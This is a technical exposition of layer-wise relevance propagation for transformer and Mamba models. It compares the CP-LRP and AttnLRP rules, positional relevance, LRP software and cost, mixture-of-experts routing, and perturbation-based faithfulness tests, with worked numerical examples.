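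CP-LRP treats the scale in normalization layers as a constant. In RMSNorm, each output is then its own input times a fixed number, so the relevance passes straight through. In the example of the vector (3, 4), the first entry gets a relevance of 1 and the second gets 0. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which is a linear operation, so the basic rule can divide the relevance among the inputs. For example, the entries 3 and 1 have a mean of 2, so the first centered value is 1, which is half of 3 minus half of 1. If the corresponding output has a relevance of 2, the inputs get 3 and −1. The scale cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the rule.

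These rules keep total relevance constant by design. Researchers tested this on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and on one that recognized handwritten digits, comparing each model's output score with the sum of the relevance over its input vectors. Relevance was conserved with CP-LRP but not with gradient×input.

Holding attention weights constant has a precedent in older recurrent networks called LSTMs, in which gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of a signal passes. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) equate CP-LRP's treatment with the "signal-take-all" rule for LSTMs, which gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In attention, the value vector is the signal and the attention weight is the gate. *XAI for Transformers* cites a theoretical justification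 from the LSTM work and evidence that the rule gave better explanations there than gradient×input.

The first implementations changed only the treatment of attention and normalization, and used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions in the MLPs. Arras and colleagues credit a 2023 study with the first LRP implementation for a complete transformer.

Achtibat and colleagues kept this treatment of normalization and derived it from a Taylor expansion around the zero vector instead of the actual input, which leaves no bias to absorb relevance. But the rule ignores how each entry affects the other outputs through the scale. In the vector (3, 4), increasing the second entry would enlarge the scale and shrink the first output, yet the rule gives the second entry zero relevance for that output. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026),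 which applies LRP to models that take images and text, therefore describes the rule as an approximation.

### AttnLRP: relevance through the attention weights

A head's output depends on its attention weights as well as on the values they multiply. In the example, equal attention to both tokens would have given 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, so the head's entire output of 2 is due to the uneven weights. CP-LRP nevertheless assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that produced those weights. Achtibat and colleagues object that this makes explanations less faithful and leaves no way to study the query and key layers. Their method, AttnLRP, therefore passes relevance through the attention weights too.

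When two activations are multiplied, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each:

R_a = R_b = R/2

The rule for a product of N factors assigns each factor 1/N of the product's relevance. For two factors, one derivation uses Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both are equally necessary and receive equal credit. The other derivation uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which credits each factor with the whole product and leaves a bias equal to minus the product. Splitting that bias evenly leaves each factor with half the product. Neither derivation takes the sizes of the factors into account, so 0.01 × 100 and 1 × 1 both lead to an equal split.

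A head's output is a sum of such products. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products with the ε-rule and then splits each share in two. For the attention weight A_ji, with which position j attends to token i, this gives

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R_jp / (2·O_jp + ε)

where V_ip is entry p of the value vector at token i, O_jp is entry p of the head's output at position j, and R_jp is that entry's relevance. In the example, the two products are 3 and −1, so the values get 1.5 and −0.5 and the attention weights get the same.

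Next, the relevance of the attention weights has to pass through softmax to the attention logits. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule

R_i(logit) = x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

in which x_i is an attention logit, s_i is the attention weight it leads to, and R_i is the relevance that this weight received. The sum runs over all the weights at this position, because raising one logit lowers every other weight. Arras and colleagues point out that this amounts to using gradient×input for the softmax layer alone. In the example, the weights have a total relevance of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The first logit gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82. The second gets 0, because its own value is 0.

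Of the 1 unit of relevance that reached the attention weights, 0.18 is therefore lost. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is appropriate. Softmax returns weights of 1/N even when all N logits are zero, so part of its output, like a neuron's bias, doesn't come from its inputs. They attribute the missing relevance to this hidden bias. They require strict conservation for products and normalization because these operations return zero when their inputs are zero.

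The last step divides the relevance of each attention logit equally between its query and its key. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), which studies disagreements between LRP and the effect of removing a token, lays out the same sequence: from the head's output to the weights and values, from the weights through softmax to the logits, and from the logits to the queries and keys. For the example, the two methods give:

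| Part of the head | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of token 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Query | 0 | 0.41 |
| Key of token 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbed by softmax | 0 | 0.18 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

AttnLRP can assign relevance to the current token because its query helps determine where the head attends, even if the head copies nothing from that token. Under CP-LRP, the token gets relevance from this head only through its own value vector.

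### How much relevance gets through softmax

The share that softmax absorbs varies a great deal with the input. In each row of this table, the head has a relevance equal to its output, and half of it reaches the attention weights:

| Attention logits | Values | Relevance of the weights | Relevance passed to the two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 3, 0 | 4, −4 | 1 | 0.82, 0 |
| ln 3 + 1, 1 | 4, −4 | 1 | 1.57, −0.75 |
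| ln 3, 0 | 4, 4 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| 10, 0 | 4, −4 | 2 | 0.002, 0 |
| ln 3, 0 | 4, −8 | 0.5 | 1.24, 0 |

When both values are 4, the head would output 4 whatever its attention weights were. The softmax rule correctly assigns no relevance to the logits, but the 2 units of relevance that reached the weights are then missing from the explanation of the input. CP-LRP would assign all 4 units to the values.

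Logits of 10 and 0 put more than 99.99% of the attention on the first token. The softmax curve is almost flat there, so a small change in the logits would hardly alter the weights, and the rule passes almost no relevance back to the logits. Yet the head's output depends heavily on attending to the first token, since equal attention would again have given 0. AttnLRP thus gives queries and keys little relevance in exactly the heads that focus most sharply on a single token. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation and note that relevance can still pass through the values in attention. A softmax on its own, such as the one that turns a model's final logits into probabilities, has no values to carry relevance. They suggest raising its temperature, a number that divides the logits and so flattens the distribution, but they did not test this.

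With values of 4 and −8, the rule passes on more relevance than the weights received. The hidden bias then has a relevance of −0.74, so the bias does not always absorb relevance.

Adding 1 to both attention logits does not change the attention weights or the head's output, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it changes the relevance of the logits from 0.82 and 0 to 1.57 and −0.75, and adding 10 instead changes it to 8.32 and −7.5. The total stays at 0.82 because the bracketed terms in the softmax rule sum to zero. The query's total relevance therefore stays at 0.41, while the keys get scores of opposite sign that grow in magnitude with the added constant.

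In a head without rotary position encoding, adding the same vector to every key changes all the attention logits at a given position by the same amount, so two models that differ only in this vector would produce identical text. AttnLRP could still give their tokens different relevance scores. CP-LRP avoids this problem because it never assigns relevance to the attention logits.

### Gated MLPs, experts and image models

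The half rule also covers gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors, one of which, the gate, comes from an activation function. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the product is 3, and the rule splits a relevance of 3 into 1.5 for each factor. The gate's share passes unchanged through its activation function, and the ε-rule then carries both shares through their matrices to the MLP's input. Without the half rule, each gated MLP would double the relevance passing through it.

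In a mixture-of-experts model, each block contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small router network that uses softmax to set how much each expert contributes for the current token. AttnLRP needs no new rule for these models because they combine operations it already covers. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP was much larger on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, than on Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as using only standard attention layers.

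Language and image models also need different rules in their linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues saw little noise in language-model heatmaps and used the ε-rule throughout. They suspect the low noise is related to text being made of discrete tokens. In image transformers, they found the kind of noise seen in deep ReLU networks and used the γ-rule in the convolutional layers and MLPs. The user has to tune γ for the model and dataset.

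For image models, the AttnLRP paper also derives a version of the softmax rule that follows only positive contributions. This version takes more computation, so the paper recommends blocking relevance at the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters. In standard image transformers, AttnLRP had only a small advantage over CP-LRP in the paper's faithfulness tests once both used the γ-rule. The choice of rule in the linear layers therefore mattered much more for these models than the treatment of attention.

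### The case for each treatment of attention

The strongest argument for AttnLRP is that the attention pattern is part of the computation. When a model answers a question about a long document, an attention head may find the right sentence by matching a query from the question with a key in that sentence. An explanation that treats attention weights as constants can show that information came from the sentence, but not why the head attended to it. AttnLRP assigns relevance scores to the queries and keys, which researchers can then trace further back through the network.

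The argument for CP-LRP is that it makes fewer questionable choices, since it never has to divide credit between an attention weight and a value. AttnLRP's equal split depends on a baseline of zero for both. Zero is an odd baseline for attention weights because they always add up to one, so a head can only move attention between tokens. Equal attention to every token might be a more natural baseline, but in the example it would give the attention pattern credit for the entire output.

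Tests have not settled whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP works better. Achtibat and colleagues report higher scores for AttnLRP in all their comparisons. Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP located a verb's grammatical subject better than CP-LRP in BERT and Llama 3 but worse in GPT-2. They could not explain the difference, since the models have largely similar components.

Both treatments remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method for image transformers that holds the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics fixed, as CP-LRP does. The 2026 work on models for images and text instead propagates relevance through softmax, because each attention weight depends on all the logits. CP-LRP is a reasonable choice for finding which tokens supplied the content of an answer, but explaining why the model attended to those tokens requires a method that gives relevance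 to queries and keys.

### Attributing relevance to position

Attention by itself does not account for word order. A head would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of tokens, so transformers add information about position. Some models add a position vector, either learned or computed from sines and cosines, to each token's input embedding. Many newer models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The attention logit then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. ALiBi instead adjusts each attention logit by an amount proportional to that distance.

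*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers overlooked position. It defines the input as pairs of a token and its position, and assigns separate relevance to the token and the position.

Where the model adds position vectors at the input, the ε-rule for addition is enough. If z = E + P, with E for an entry of the token's embedding and P for the same entry of the position vector, then

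R(P) = P · R(z) / (E + P + ε)

If a token's embedding entry is 3, its position entry is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, splitting the relevance in proportion gives 1.5 to the token and 0.5 to the position. A heatmap that shows only the token's 1.5 breaks conservation, because its values no longer add up to the output. Bakish and colleagues found that position accounted for 17% of the relevance in the Tiny version of DeiT, an image transformer, 22% in Small and 9% in Base.

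Relevance is lost only if the explanation stops at the token embedding and discards the position encoding's share. If it stops at the sum z, the total is conserved, but each token's score also includes the relevance of its position. The conservation test in *XAI for Transformers* stopped at z, since its input vectors already included the position encoding. The new rule therefore separates token relevance from position relevance, which a heatmap computed at z adds together.

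Rotary encoding raises a different problem. The rotation takes place inside every attention layer, and AttnLRP treats it as a fixed step on the way to the query and key. No relevance is lost, but none of it goes to position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix as an input in its own right. Since the model multiplies this matrix by the query or key, they apply AttnLRP's half rule:

R(rotation at position i) = ½ R(rotated query i) + ½ R(rotated key i)

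The remaining relevance passes to the unrotated query and key. Each layer stores positional relevance separately, so that negative values in one layer can't cancel positive values in another. For the final heatmap, the method adds up the relevance of each token and its position across all layers, keeping only the positive entries. The propagation rules conserve relevance, but a heatmap without the negative entries generally does not add up to the logit and cannot show evidence against the prediction.

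Bakish and colleagues constructed a small attention layer with ALiBi to show that ignoring position can make an explanation useless. All its query, key and value weights are zero, and each value is just a bias b. The output at the second token then depends on the distance to the first token, not on what either token is. AttnLRP gives both tokens zero relevance because the value's relevance goes to its bias and the attention logit's relevance goes to queries and keys that are zero. The new rules give relevance to the positions. But the calculation leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights add up to one. Since both tokens have the value b, the output would then be b regardless of distance. The example shows how relevance can vanish, but in a real head, position would matter only if the values differed between tokens.

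They also tested their heatmaps by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance and tracking how the model's output changed. This table gives the resulting errors when they added tokens, where lower is better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Token and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
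| Llama 3 8B, next-token prediction | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The full method reduced the error by 15% for Llama 2, 39% for Tiny-LLaMA, and 8% and 3% for the two tasks with Llama 3. The paper's text gives its gain on Tiny-LLaMA as 51%, but according to the paper's own numbers, the position-only version achieved that gain. When the team removed tokens instead, the full method was slightly worse than AttnLRP on Tiny-LLaMA (an error of 4.08 compared with 4.03). A second measure, the area under the curve of the model's activation, improved by about 3% for multiple-choice questions and 0.5% for next-token prediction. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position mattered less in the second task because its Wikipedia texts were relatively long.

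Keeping a separate store for each layer contributed to these results. Without it, the error for Llama 2 on film reviews rose from 6.52 to 7.12.

On images, the team masked patches of ImageNet photographs and measured how well DeiT kept its original prediction. When they masked the least relevant patches first, the new method improved the score by an average of 4 points across the three model sizes. When they masked the most relevant patches first, which should lower the score quickly if the heatmap is good, it did worse than AttnLRP in half the comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. The overlap between the heatmap and the object rose slightly, from 50.1% to 51.4% in DeiT Base and from 52.9% to 55.9% in DeiT Tiny. In the paper's examples, positional relevance covered a whole snake, bird or shark, while AttnLRP concentrated on a few patches, such as a bird's beak.

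Surprisingly, position alone explains a prediction as well as AttnLRP does, or better. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier methods overlooked an important signal. With rotary encoding, though, the rule allows another explanation. It gives a rotation half of the relevance that the rotated query and key received, so a position-only heatmap also records which tokens took part in query–key matching in each layer. Some of the gain may come from collecting this relevance layer by layer, before it can cancel further down, and have little to do with position. One could test this by collecting the relevance of the unrotated queries and keys in the same way and checking whether the resulting heatmaps do equally well.

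## Computing relevance in large models: software, cost and other architectures

Early LRP software needed a hand-written backward function for every type of layer. For transformers, a few small changes to the forward pass are now enough to make the gradient code in any deep learning library return relevance.

### Relevance from ordinary gradients

Libraries such as PyTorch record the operations of the forward pass and then apply the chain rule backward through that record. Multiplying each resulting gradient by its activation gives gradient×input, which in a linear layer already equals the basic LRP rule. Suppose neuron j has the sum z_j and the gradient g_j, so that its relevance is R_j = z_j g_j. The chain rule gives input x_i the gradient Σ_j w_ij g_j, and multiplying by x_i yields

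R_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij g_j = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

Linear layers therefore need no change. The operations that do need one are those in which activations multiply or divide each other, and activation functions. In each of these, the programmer marks some factor as a constant. This leaves the output as it was but changes the gradient. PyTorch's command for this is "detach"; the pseudocode below, which follows Arras and colleagues, calls it "freeze":

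```
# attention head under CP-LRP
weights = softmax(query · keys)
output  = freeze(weights) · values

# LayerNorm (RMSNorm leaves out the mean)
scale   = sqrt(variance(x) + ε)
output  = (x − mean(x)) / freeze(scale)

# product of two activations, as in a gated MLP
half    = 0.5 × gate × value
output  = half + freeze(half)

# activation function g
output  = x × freeze(g(x) / x)
```

The attention head in the earlier example had weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and −4. When the weights are frozen, they are the gradients with respect to the values, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives relevances of 3 and −1, as CP-LRP requires. The gated MLP example had a gate of 0.5 and a value of 6. Freezing half the product cuts the gradient for the value from 0.5 to 0.25 and the gradient for the gate from 6 to 3, so each factor gets a relevance of 1.5.

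AttnLRP uses the halved product in attention as well and leaves softmax unchanged, because its softmax rule is already gradient×input. Rules that favor positive contributions can be implemented the same way. For α1β0, the programmer multiplies the sum of the positive contributions by a frozen correction factor that restores the true output.

The 2023 study that first applied LRP to a complete transformer already worked this way. Arras and colleagues extended the method to AttnLRP and proved that it gives the same relevance as the explicit rules. Their software, LRPx, changes only the nonlinear layers, whereas LXT, the original AttnLRP software, overwrites the backward function of every layer. LRPx also never divides by a neuron's sum, so it needs no stabilizer ε, whose size is somewhat arbitrary. In their tests, LRPx was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on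 a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters. They also suggest checking for bugs by setting all biases to zero, in which case the relevance of the input tokens should add up to the logit.

Older toolkits remain in use. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP and related methods, as the most flexible toolkit available. Users attach a rule to each module, such as a linear layer or a convolution, and have to rearrange modules that don't fit. LXT builds on Zennit and needs a modified copy of each architecture. In December 2025 the supported architectures were Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers.

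### Time, memory and access

LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the input is. Removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001 passes, including one for the intact prompt. LRP's backward pass also gives the relevance of every hidden neuron. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a removal method would have to start again at each layer to get the same information. However, each backward pass explains only one number, so explaining every token of a 200-token answer separately takes 200 backward passes.

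LRP needs more memory than removal methods because the backward pass uses activations from the forward pass. Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique from training, reduces this memory use by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest when needed. *Adding Recurrence to Pretrained Transformers for Improved Efficiency and Context Size* (2020) gives the example of a network with 100 equally wide layers that stores the output of every tenth layer. When the backward pass reaches layer 95, the software recomputes layers 91 to 99 from the stored output of layer 90. It holds activations for about 20 layers at a time instead of 100, and requires one extra forward pass in total. With the best spacing, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a network four times as deep needs only about twice as much. In transformers, programmers usually store the output of every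 block instead. Memory still grows in proportion to depth, but the software holds the large attention activations of only one block at a time.

*Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) reports that checkpointing lowered memory use in training, but that memory still grew with the number of tokens. LRP stores the same kind of activations, so explaining very long documents still takes a lot of memory.

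Access is a stricter limit, because LRP needs the model's weights and its activations for the input in question. A company that offers a model only through a website or programming interface provides neither, so only its own staff can apply LRP to the model. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, suggest approximating the missing gradients but did not try this. Outside researchers can still remove parts of the input and observe the output, or run LRP on an openly released model and hope that the closed one works similarly.

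### DynamicLRP: rules for single operations

New architectures keep combining the same basic operations in new modules. Lee and Millan Arias therefore wrote rules for 47 operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping, instead of for whole modules. Their software, DynamicLRP, passes relevance through the computation graph, which is the record of operations that PyTorch makes for computing gradients. The user does not have to modify the model.

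The difficulty is that PyTorch stores only what the gradients need. For an addition c = a + b, both derivatives are 1 whatever the values of a and b, so PyTorch stores neither. LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of c. At such a point DynamicLRP creates a "promise", a record of the relevance that it still has to divide:

1. The software continues down the graph from a and from b, noting each operation it passes.
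2. On each path it stops at the first operation whose output it can recover from stored values.
3. It repeats the noted operations in forward order to reconstruct a and b.
4. It divides the relevance of c and passes the shares down the two paths.

Residual connections can deadlock this procedure. Because a block's input also bypasses the block, propagation along one path may halt until the software finds a value that it can reach only by continuing along that same path. DynamicLRP resolves this by letting the search for values continue past the point that relevance has reached.

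The paper illustrates promises with a rule that divides relevance by absolute size, so that a's share is |a| / (|a| + |b|). If a is 3, b is −1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, this rule assigns them 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the basic rule assigns them 3 and −1. Both rules conserve the total, but the absolute version hides that b counted against the output. Someone therefore still has to choose the rules, even when the backward pass is automated.

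Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for text, images, audio and charts. DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs, or 99.92%. Of the 25 exceptions, 24 were one variant of a splitting operation in Mamba. None of the 15 was a mixture-of-experts model. Coverage also shows only that the software can finish its backward pass, so they tested the quality of the heatmaps separately. On two image models they masked the least relevant parts first and then the most relevant parts first, and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better:

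| Model and software | Area | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Zennit | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16, DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| Vision transformer, AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| Vision transformer, DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |

The tie on the vision transformer is expected, since DynamicLRP was set to imitate AttnLRP's recommended rules for such models. It is good evidence that the general software reproduces the specialized one. The higher memory use comes from keeping the whole computation graph.

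They also explained the outputs of two models that find answers in a passage. The most relevant token was inside the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large, and inside the model's own answer in 97.5% and 98.6%, respectively. Both models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the tests don't establish how the method performs on much larger ones.

### MambaLRP: models without attention

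Mamba, introduced in 2023, is a language model architecture that replaces attention with a running state. Attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the input length. A state-space model such as Mamba reads tokens in order and updates a fixed-size vector, which makes the cost proportional to length:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old state remains, B_t how much of the new input enters, and C_t what the model reads out. In a selective state-space model, these three matrices depend on the input, so the model can keep some tokens and discard others.

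Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied gradient×input to Mamba and found three places where the total relevance changes.

The first is the SiLU activation function, which multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on x. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient×input assigns x a relevance of 2.18. MambaLRP treats the multiplier as a constant, so x receives a relevance of 1.76, equal to the output.

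The state update causes the largest error. Suppose the old state is 2, A_t is 0.5, the input x_t is 3 and B_t is 1, so the new state is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If B_t is a constant, the old state gets a relevance of 1 and the input gets 3. But if the model computes B_t as x_t / 3, the input's term is x_t² / 3, and gradient×input gives the input 6, so the total is 7 instead of 4. MambaLRP freezes A_t, B_t and C_t at their values for the current input, which restores the total to 4.

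Finally, each Mamba block multiplies the output of the state-space part by a gate. Both factors depend on the block's input, so the relevance doubles. MambaLRP halves it by treating half of the product as a constant, as in a gated MLP.

The team tested what each correction contributes by leaving it out. They scored the heatmaps by the area between masking curves, for a model that classifies film reviews and for Vision Mamba on photographs:

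| Version | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All three corrections | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU correction | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate correction | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen instead of halved | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the state correction | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the whole gate conserves relevance but scored lower than leaving the doubling uncorrected, so conservation alone was not enough to make a good rule here. On the photographs, the best competing method, which treats Mamba's computation as a form of attention, scored 2.676. Plain gradient×input scored −0.018, no better than random.

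MambaLRP combines the two treatments of attention described earlier. Like CP-LRP, it freezes the quantities that control what the model keeps, and like AttnLRP, it shares relevance between a gate and its signal. As a result, a heatmap can show that a distant token contributed through the state, but it gives no direct credit to the tokens that caused the model to retain it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the method to study such distant contributions in a small Mamba model as it continued 127 long texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the highly relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread over the whole text. When the model generated "1972" as an album's release year, for example, the relevant tokens included earlier dates in the passage.

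### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

The router in a mixture-of-experts model selects which experts run, usually only the few that score highest for the current token, and weights their outputs. Achtibat and colleagues say these routers make attribution particularly difficult. AttnLRP's rules cover the weights, but the choice of experts is discrete and has no useful gradient.

Suppose the two chosen experts output 10 and 4, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sum is 6 + 1.6 = 7.6. If we freeze the weights, the experts get relevances of 6 and 1.6. The half rule gives them 3 and 0.8 and sends the other 3.8 to the router. Both methods give no relevance to an expert that narrowly missed selection, even if a slightly different input would have selected it and changed the answer. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) uses a method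 close to freezing. It explains each selected expert separately and adds up the scores, weighted by the router.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much expert selection adds to the error of integrated gradients. The router may select different experts at different points on the line from the baseline to the real input, and each switch makes the output jump by an amount that the gradients miss. On 60 questions to the model OLMoE, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should explain was 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. When Nguyen used the real input's selection at every step, the gap fell to 37% and 17%. LRP avoids these jumps because it works only at the real input, where the selection is already fixed. Its explanation therefore describes how the chosen experts produced the output, but not why the router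 chose them.

Explaining the router's choice of experts requires a different starting point. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) tested methods that trace the boundary between the second-ranked expert, the last selected, and the third-ranked expert, the first excluded, to earlier parts of the model. Simple gradient-based scores predicted which parts would affect the routing at least as well as a specialized method. LRP could provide a contrastive explanation by starting from the difference between these two experts' router scores, though the resulting relevance might still be hard to interpret. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that no single concept describes when an expert is active, and instead characterizes each expert by a combination of features.

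## Testing whether relevance reflects what the model uses

Many propagation rules conserve relevance but give different heatmaps for the same output, so researchers try to choose between them by faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model uses. Nobody knows the true contributions inside a large network, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. The most common test removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. Another checks whether relevance falls on words that a person would expect the model to rely on, such as the subject of a verb. Researchers also compare relevance with the effect of removing single features, as in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, or with the effect of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input.

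### The perturbation test

The removal test started with images, where it is called pixel-flipping. In its current form it has five steps:

1. Rank the input features by relevance.
2. Replace the most relevant feature with a neutral value, such as zero, and record the model's output.
3. Leave that replacement in place, replace the next feature, and continue until none of the original input is left.
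4. Start again from the original input, this time beginning with the least relevant feature.
5. Average the output over each run and subtract the first average from the second. This is the area between the two output curves.

With a faithful heatmap, the output should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, which makes the area large.

Suppose a model gives the review "a truly wonderful film" a logit of 8 for "positive". The word "wonderful" contributes 4 and "film" contributes 1. "Truly" adds 3, but only if "wonderful" is present, and "a" adds nothing. A heatmap that ranks the words "wonderful", "truly", "film", "a" gives these curves:

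| Tokens removed | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 5.4 |

The area is 3.4. A second heatmap that ranks "film" ahead of "truly" has averages of 1.8 and 5.0, for an area of 3.2. On the first run alone, the second heatmap would score better, because "truly" contributes nothing once "wonderful" is gone. The reverse run removes "truly" while "wonderful" is still there, so it captures the contribution of "truly". A random ranking has an expected area of zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

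The test uses only the ranking of the features, so it can't check whether the sizes of the scores are right. The first heatmap would get 3.4 whether "wonderful" had a relevance of 5 or 500. To check the sizes, researchers can remove a fixed number of features and compare the drop in the output with the sum of the removed features' scores.

### Unnatural inputs and the choice of replacement

As in occlusion analysis, an input with missing parts may be unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random noise to a comparison of attribution methods and concluded that the output falls both because the information in the pixels is lost and because an image with isolated changed pixels is unusual. Samek and colleagues saw a related problem with integrated gradients. The output at first fell faster than with LRP or occlusion,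 but then leveled off. They linked this to adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network without removing what it recognizes.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing features. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs. They built 40 versions of the test by varying the patch size, how the patches were filled and the network, and used each version to rank the same attribution methods. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. When they removed the most relevant patches first and filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, integrated gradients ranked above LRP. When a diffusion model filled the gaps with plausible content instead, LRP ranked first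 and integrated gradients ranked below even the plain gradient. Someone promoting a method could therefore pick the version of the test that favors it.

How strange an altered image is to a network also depends on how the network was trained. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images still recognized objects confidently when uniform patches covered much of the picture, but a ResNet-50 with standard training did not.

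Blücher and colleagues proposed the area between the two curves as a remedy. Suppose that every missing token in the film review also lowers the logit by 1 because the text looks odd. The two averages fall from 2.0 and 5.4 to 0 and 3.4, but the area is still 3.4. This effect cancels exactly only if it depends on how many tokens are missing, not on which ones. The measure worked well in practice, as the 40 versions of the test gave only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighboring, low-ranked methods. But both networks were ResNets, so the rankings may not be as stable for transformers or text.

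Shapley values outperformed LRP in the final comparison, which used a standard ResNet-50 and 25 patches per image. On a scale with a maximum of 1, Shapley values scored between 0.40 and 0.47, LRP 0.35 and integrated gradients 0.23. Shapley values have an advantage in this test because their calculation also removes patches, but they stayed ahead of LRP even when the test filled the removed patches differently. However, they take far more computation.

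### Tests for language models

Text raises the same problem. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive at 0.78 and an empty input at 0.50. If we delete everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve 0.22 of the original 0.28 difference from the empty input, or 79%. If we instead replace the other words with words from unrelated reviews, the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%.

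Basu and Chakraborty also compare each heatmap with chance. They keep the top 20% of tokens and count how often these preserve more of the prediction than 50 random sets of the same size. This comparison matters because removing almost any part of a text damages the output, which can make a poor heatmap look good. They apply it to attention weights and gradients, but not to LRP, on seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of 56 cases with deletion, the heatmap did worse than random tokens. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, however, replacement usually gave the higher figure, so neither procedure is always stricter. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing results only when the perturbations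 are identical.

Researchers have tried to make the altered inputs less strange. One way is to fine-tune the model on inputs with missing parts, but then the model being tested is not the one people use. Another is to remove features less abruptly. In soft perturbation, each token's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the probability of keeping that token. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method whose scores are higher on average keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 keep 30% of the tokens on average. Their square roots are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2,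 which keep 50% on average and leave the ranking unchanged.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two versions of the test that bear on the dispute between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. In the first, the model recomputes its attention weights after each perturbation, so a missing token can change where the heads attend. In the second, the attention weights stay at their original values, as CP-LRP assumes, and only the token's content is lost. A method that assigns relevance to queries and keys should benefit more from the first version.

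*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, removes tokens in at most 20 groups to save forward passes. It blurs image regions instead of blanking them and replaces words in the question with padding tokens. It keeps the model's generated reasoning fixed because that is the text to be explained.

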